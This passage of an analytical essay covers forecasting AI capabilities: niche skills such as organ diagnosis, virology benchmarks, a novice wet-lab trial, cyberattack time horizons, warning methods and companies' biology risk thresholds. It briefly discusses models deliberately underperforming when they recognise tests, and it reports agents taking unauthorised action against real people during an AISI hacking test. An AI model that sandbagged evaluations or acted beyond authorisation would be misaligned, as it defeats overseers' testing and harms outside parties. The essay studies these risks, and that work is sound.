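Checkable results help even if no laboratory uses them for training, because the user can reject bad answers. If a technician can test three of a model's suggestions, and each has an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one works is 78%. Real suggestions often share the same mistake, so the true figure would be lower. The two extra suggestions help much less if nobody can tell which one is right.

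A forecaster should also set *u* higher when the skill is close to ones that models have been trained in, as organ diagnosis is to finding faults in software and cars. The models that failed at Angry Birds could often describe the physics correctly, but choosing a precise shot was far from anything they did well.

How many errors people can tolerate depends on how they will use the answers. A technician who wants ideas can use a model that is often wrong, but a church can't rely on such a model to switch off the blower at the right moment unattended. A forecaster should lower *u* sharply when the skill has to work every time.

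These features overlap, so multiplying a separate penalty for each would count some problems twice. Starting with a familiar case and adjusting is safer. The chances below are again only illustrations.

| Skill, if nobody targets it | Difference from the main example | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of 70% of organ faults | None | 35% |
| Including the right cause among three suggestions for 70% of faults | More tolerant of errors | 60% |
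| Finding 70% of faults in an undocumented switching system | Almost no written data | 10% |
| Adjusting the pipes to suit a building as well as a good organ builder | Few records, no agreed right answer, and delicate physical work | 2% |

### When targeting becomes cheap

The chance that someone targets a niche is rising because AI agents can now do much of the development work. An organ builders' association that has recordings labelled by pipe could ask an agent to write and test a program that identifies which pipe is sounding. A general model that is poor at recognising sounds could then use the program.

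Agents are already fairly good at this kind of work. *AgentGA* (2026) describes a system of agents that write and improve programs for data-science contests. The system reached the top tenth of the human leaderboard in 4 of 16 contests, while AutoGluon, an established tool that builds predictive models automatically, did so in 1. The contests provided prepared data and a scoring rule, which an organ association would have to supply itself.

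Agents can also write practice tasks. At the prices laboratories have paid, 200 organ tasks would cost at least $40,000. If an agent drafted each task for $5 and a technician paid $60 an hour spent 15 minutes correcting it, the total would be $4,000. Full-scale RL would still be expensive, but the association could tune a small open-weight model or put the best cases in a prompt.

Targeting a skill also takes fewer people inside laboratories. OpenAI's gold-medal effort took three people two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They could work that quickly because they started with OpenAI's models and general training methods, which had cost far more to develop.

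If cheaper targeting raised *t* from 20% to 60% in the organ example, the spillover forecast would rise from 44% to 62%, and the investment forecast from about 18% to 49%. The gap between them would halve, from 26 percentage points to 13. People with opposite views of how AI learns could then make fairly similar forecasts, because both would expect somebody to train AI in the skill.

But a few volunteers with an agent are less likely to succeed than a well-funded laboratory. In the Angry Birds contest, for example, small teams targeted a skill for years and still fell short. If *s* fell from 80% to 50% as *t* rose to 60%, the spillover forecast would stay at 44%, and the investment forecast would be 31%.

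The three chances can also affect one another. If a general model becomes almost good enough at organ diagnosis without special training, technicians will notice, and some will start collecting cases to improve it. Partial spillover makes targeting more likely, so a forecaster should raise *t* when models begin to show promise. The forecast should also specify whether a tool or data set built by users counts as targeting. Otherwise, the two sides could dispute who was right even after agreeing that models have the skill.

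## How can dangerous capabilities be predicted when nobody trains for them?

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, although testers have sometimes found one before a model's public release. Spending is a particularly poor guide. AI companies don't want to sell help with biological weapons, so a forecaster who looked only at investment would put the chance of models gaining that skill near zero. In the formula for combining the three chances, *t* is almost zero for such a skill, so the forecast depends almost entirely on *u*, the chance of success if nobody targets it.

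Weapons-related skill gets plenty of related training, even though no company wants it, because companies invest in closely related skills. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites biomedical and security organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Even individual requests are hard to classify as safe or dangerous. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change that cut the number of biology queries the system handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of those queries were ordinary questions about health or schoolwork.

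### A virology test that models passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, most of which include images, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

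*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and models compare on a virology test. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. With five statements, guessing would work about 3% of the time. Experts averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except language models and colleagues. In the original 2025 study, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

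The result came years earlier than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median answer was after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

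The experts also estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill over 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if a model matched the top team by early 2026. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths in that year. Yet when the institute surveyed a different panel after o3's result, the median forecast for a similar disaster was 0.3%. The two panels may simply have had different views, but people may also give a test result less weight after it happens than they predicted they would.

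### Novices in a real laboratory

A model's high test score matters most if the model lets people do something they couldn't do before. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

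The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts beforehand from virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

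| | Finished with internet only | Finished with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters therefore underestimated models on the virology test and overestimated them in the laboratory. The virologists made the largest errors, although they knew the work best.

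Only five of 76 people in one group and four of 77 in the other finished, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

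Participants had to finish all three core tasks, so help with one of them barely changed the overall success rate. If the models raised success at growing cells by a quarter but didn't help with the other two tasks, the share of people finishing all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person out of 77.

### Why test scores and practical help differ

Experts write the questions on a virology test, so each question already states the problem in the right technical terms. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

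Some of the work is also hard to describe in words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. A pipe organ technician would have the same trouble learning from text how hard to press on a pipe.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit when the whole task took place on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which put them above the experts. On a similar test about dangerous pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Only ten people took these written tests, but the gaps are large. Models working alone usually scored higher still, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

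In one long virology exercise, however, people with models did no better than people without them. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The result fits the earlier distinction between facts and method, but the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer, which may also have affected the outcome.

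A forecast of danger therefore has to specify who is using the model. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and already know how to handle cells. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but their record on this question is poor.

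### How fast is hacking skill growing?

Computer attacks don't have the same gap between advice and action, because a model can type the commands itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' skill at these attacks with time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes.

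In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Starting from 16 minutes, the original doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about two hours after two years, while the revised 4.7 months gives just over nine hours. Defenders would prepare for a short break-in under the first estimate and for a full day's work by a skilled attacker under the second.

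Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This second, independent estimate strengthens the evidence that growth has sped up. But AISI's tests can no longer measure the best models well, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

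AISI also calculated that METR's time horizon for ordinary software work had been doubling every 4.2 months, close to AISI's own figure for cyberattacks. The similar rates could come from programming skill carrying over to attacks or from separate investment in each skill.

### Four ways to get a warning

Testers can look for a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. Each method below relies on a different assumption.

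| Method | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from general capability | The dangerous skill keeps rising in step with general progress | New training or a single missing skill breaks the pattern |
| Tracking component skills | Testers know all the necessary parts and how they combine | They overlook a part, or the model finds another route |
| Strong prompting and fine-tuning | Testers try at least as hard as a future attacker | More computing time or better tools reveal more skill later |
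| Testing at intervals during training | The skill grows gradually between tests | It jumps after the last test |

Extrapolating from general capability takes the least work because it needs only ordinary benchmarks. It works if the general capability factor explains most of the dangerous skill, and knowledge of weapons has tended to rise with that factor. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's security index. At AISI's February rate, the time horizon nearly triples in seven months.

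Tracking each step of a project can give an earlier warning than counting finished projects. In the novice trial, people with models got further through the steps even though no more of them finished. One weak step can hide how strong the others are. Suppose a project has three steps, and a user's chances of completing them are 70%, 20% and 50%. The chance of finishing is 7%. If a new tool raises only the 20% to 80%, the chance of finishing becomes 28%. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems already make far fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back.

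Evaluators who use strong prompting and fine-tuning have difficulty knowing when to stop. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates horizons, but allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. It thinks performance would probably keep rising beyond that. A failed test therefore shows what a model can't do within a particular budget.

A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Fine-tuning is a partial remedy, because a model that hides a skill may need only a few examples to show it, while a model that lacks the skill usually needs many to learn it.

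Testing at intervals during training would ideally catch a skill while it is still weak, but results can quickly go out of date, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. A later version of the model completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the early version. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone relying on the first test would have underestimated the model that partners were using.

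The methods work best together because they fail for different reasons. A developer could run quick automated tests at every stage of training and begin slower trials with people when general capability or an important component rises. Trials with people are too slow to provide the early signal. One like the novice trial takes months, and by then the developer may have a newer model.

### How companies choose what to test

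A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what protection they require. The large companies mostly start from a possible disaster and work backwards. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities it would need to cause that harm. This is a sensible way to handle spillover because the list of dangerous capabilities doesn't depend on what the company meant to train.

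OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked a capability only if its potential harm was plausible, severe, measurable, substantially new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, computer attacks and AI self-improvement, and left several less understood dangers for further research. The measurability condition keeps a company from making promises it can't check, but it also excludes some dangers just because nobody has built a good test yet.

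*AI and biological risk*, a review of these policies, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both focused more on biological weapons than on other weapons of mass destruction. Both companies used question-and-answer tests, had specialists try to get dangerous help from the models, and ran trials to measure how much a model helps people.

### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

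In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, the company called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for any earlier model, and said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic still added protections against both kinds of weapon, and proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes. Such levels would make component tracking part of the policy and let a company respond without first deciding that its model had crossed the final threshold.

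In August, Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help make a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that the decision relied heavily on tests that need people to run them. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

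Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. It gave teams 16 hours to work on two hard scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the equivalent exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which details mattered.

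The time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so the decision depended on which measure mattered more. The low feasibility is a good reason to think that Mythos 5.2 could not replace a rare expert. But if judgement is the last obstacle, a modest improvement in judgement could suddenly make years of accumulated skill in reading papers and analysing data useful.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind. He expects some future model to bring a step change, and wrote that he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His doubt seems justified, because the exercise measures what one model can do with a few teams, and a series of modest improvements is little help in predicting when the remaining weakness will disappear. Publishing a trigger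 beforehand, such as three reports scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility, would at least make it harder to explain away a worrying result.

### A capability on no list

A company may test for a capability that its formal policy leaves out. Anthropic's August report still excluded computer attacks from its core threat models because the company thought them unlikely to be catastrophic enough by themselves, which Mowshowitz found odd. But Anthropic tests every leading model for hacking and restricts access to the strongest ones, so the exclusion made little practical difference, although it left more to the company's discretion.

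Nobody tests for a capability that nobody has thought of, so users will probably find it first. A historian discovered how well Gemini read old letters, and hobbyists discovered that a text model could play chess. They published what they found, but a criminal who discovered that a model was unusually good at a new kind of fraud would keep quiet, and the company might learn of it only from the victims.

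Tests for one danger can reveal another if somebody reads the full record of what the model did. During a routine hacking test in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The finding concerned the agents' behaviour more than their skill, but it would not have shown up in a score alone. Developers could also give each new model a few dozen tasks in each of many unrelated fields and investigate any unexpected jump in scores. That would catch some skills nobody had listed in advance, with little testing, but only in the fields included.

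### Does testing before release work well enough?

Defenders of the present system can point to successes. Anthropic discovered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill in time to hold back a public release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* explains that the company released its next leading model in two forms in June, with stronger safeguards on the public one. Neither precaution required anyone to predict when the advance would come. If testers can reliably detect a skill in a finished model, a company can wait for the test results before deciding what to release.

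This reply is stronger for hacking than for biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the warning signs in computer security were relatively clear, because experts had long agreed which milestones would make a model useful to attackers. A tester can also let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. A tester can't responsibly check a model's skill with biological weapons by having someone build one, so the evidence for biology will always be less direct.

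Detecting a skill in one company's model also leaves only limited time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. In hacking tests, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A developer can keep its own model behind filters, but within a year somebody may be able to download an equally capable one and remove its safeguards.

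Some protections would help no matter when AI gained the dangerous skill. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that leading models stayed closed and well protected, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening orders is especially valuable when forecasts are this uncertain, because it works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a leading model, a downloaded one or a textbook.
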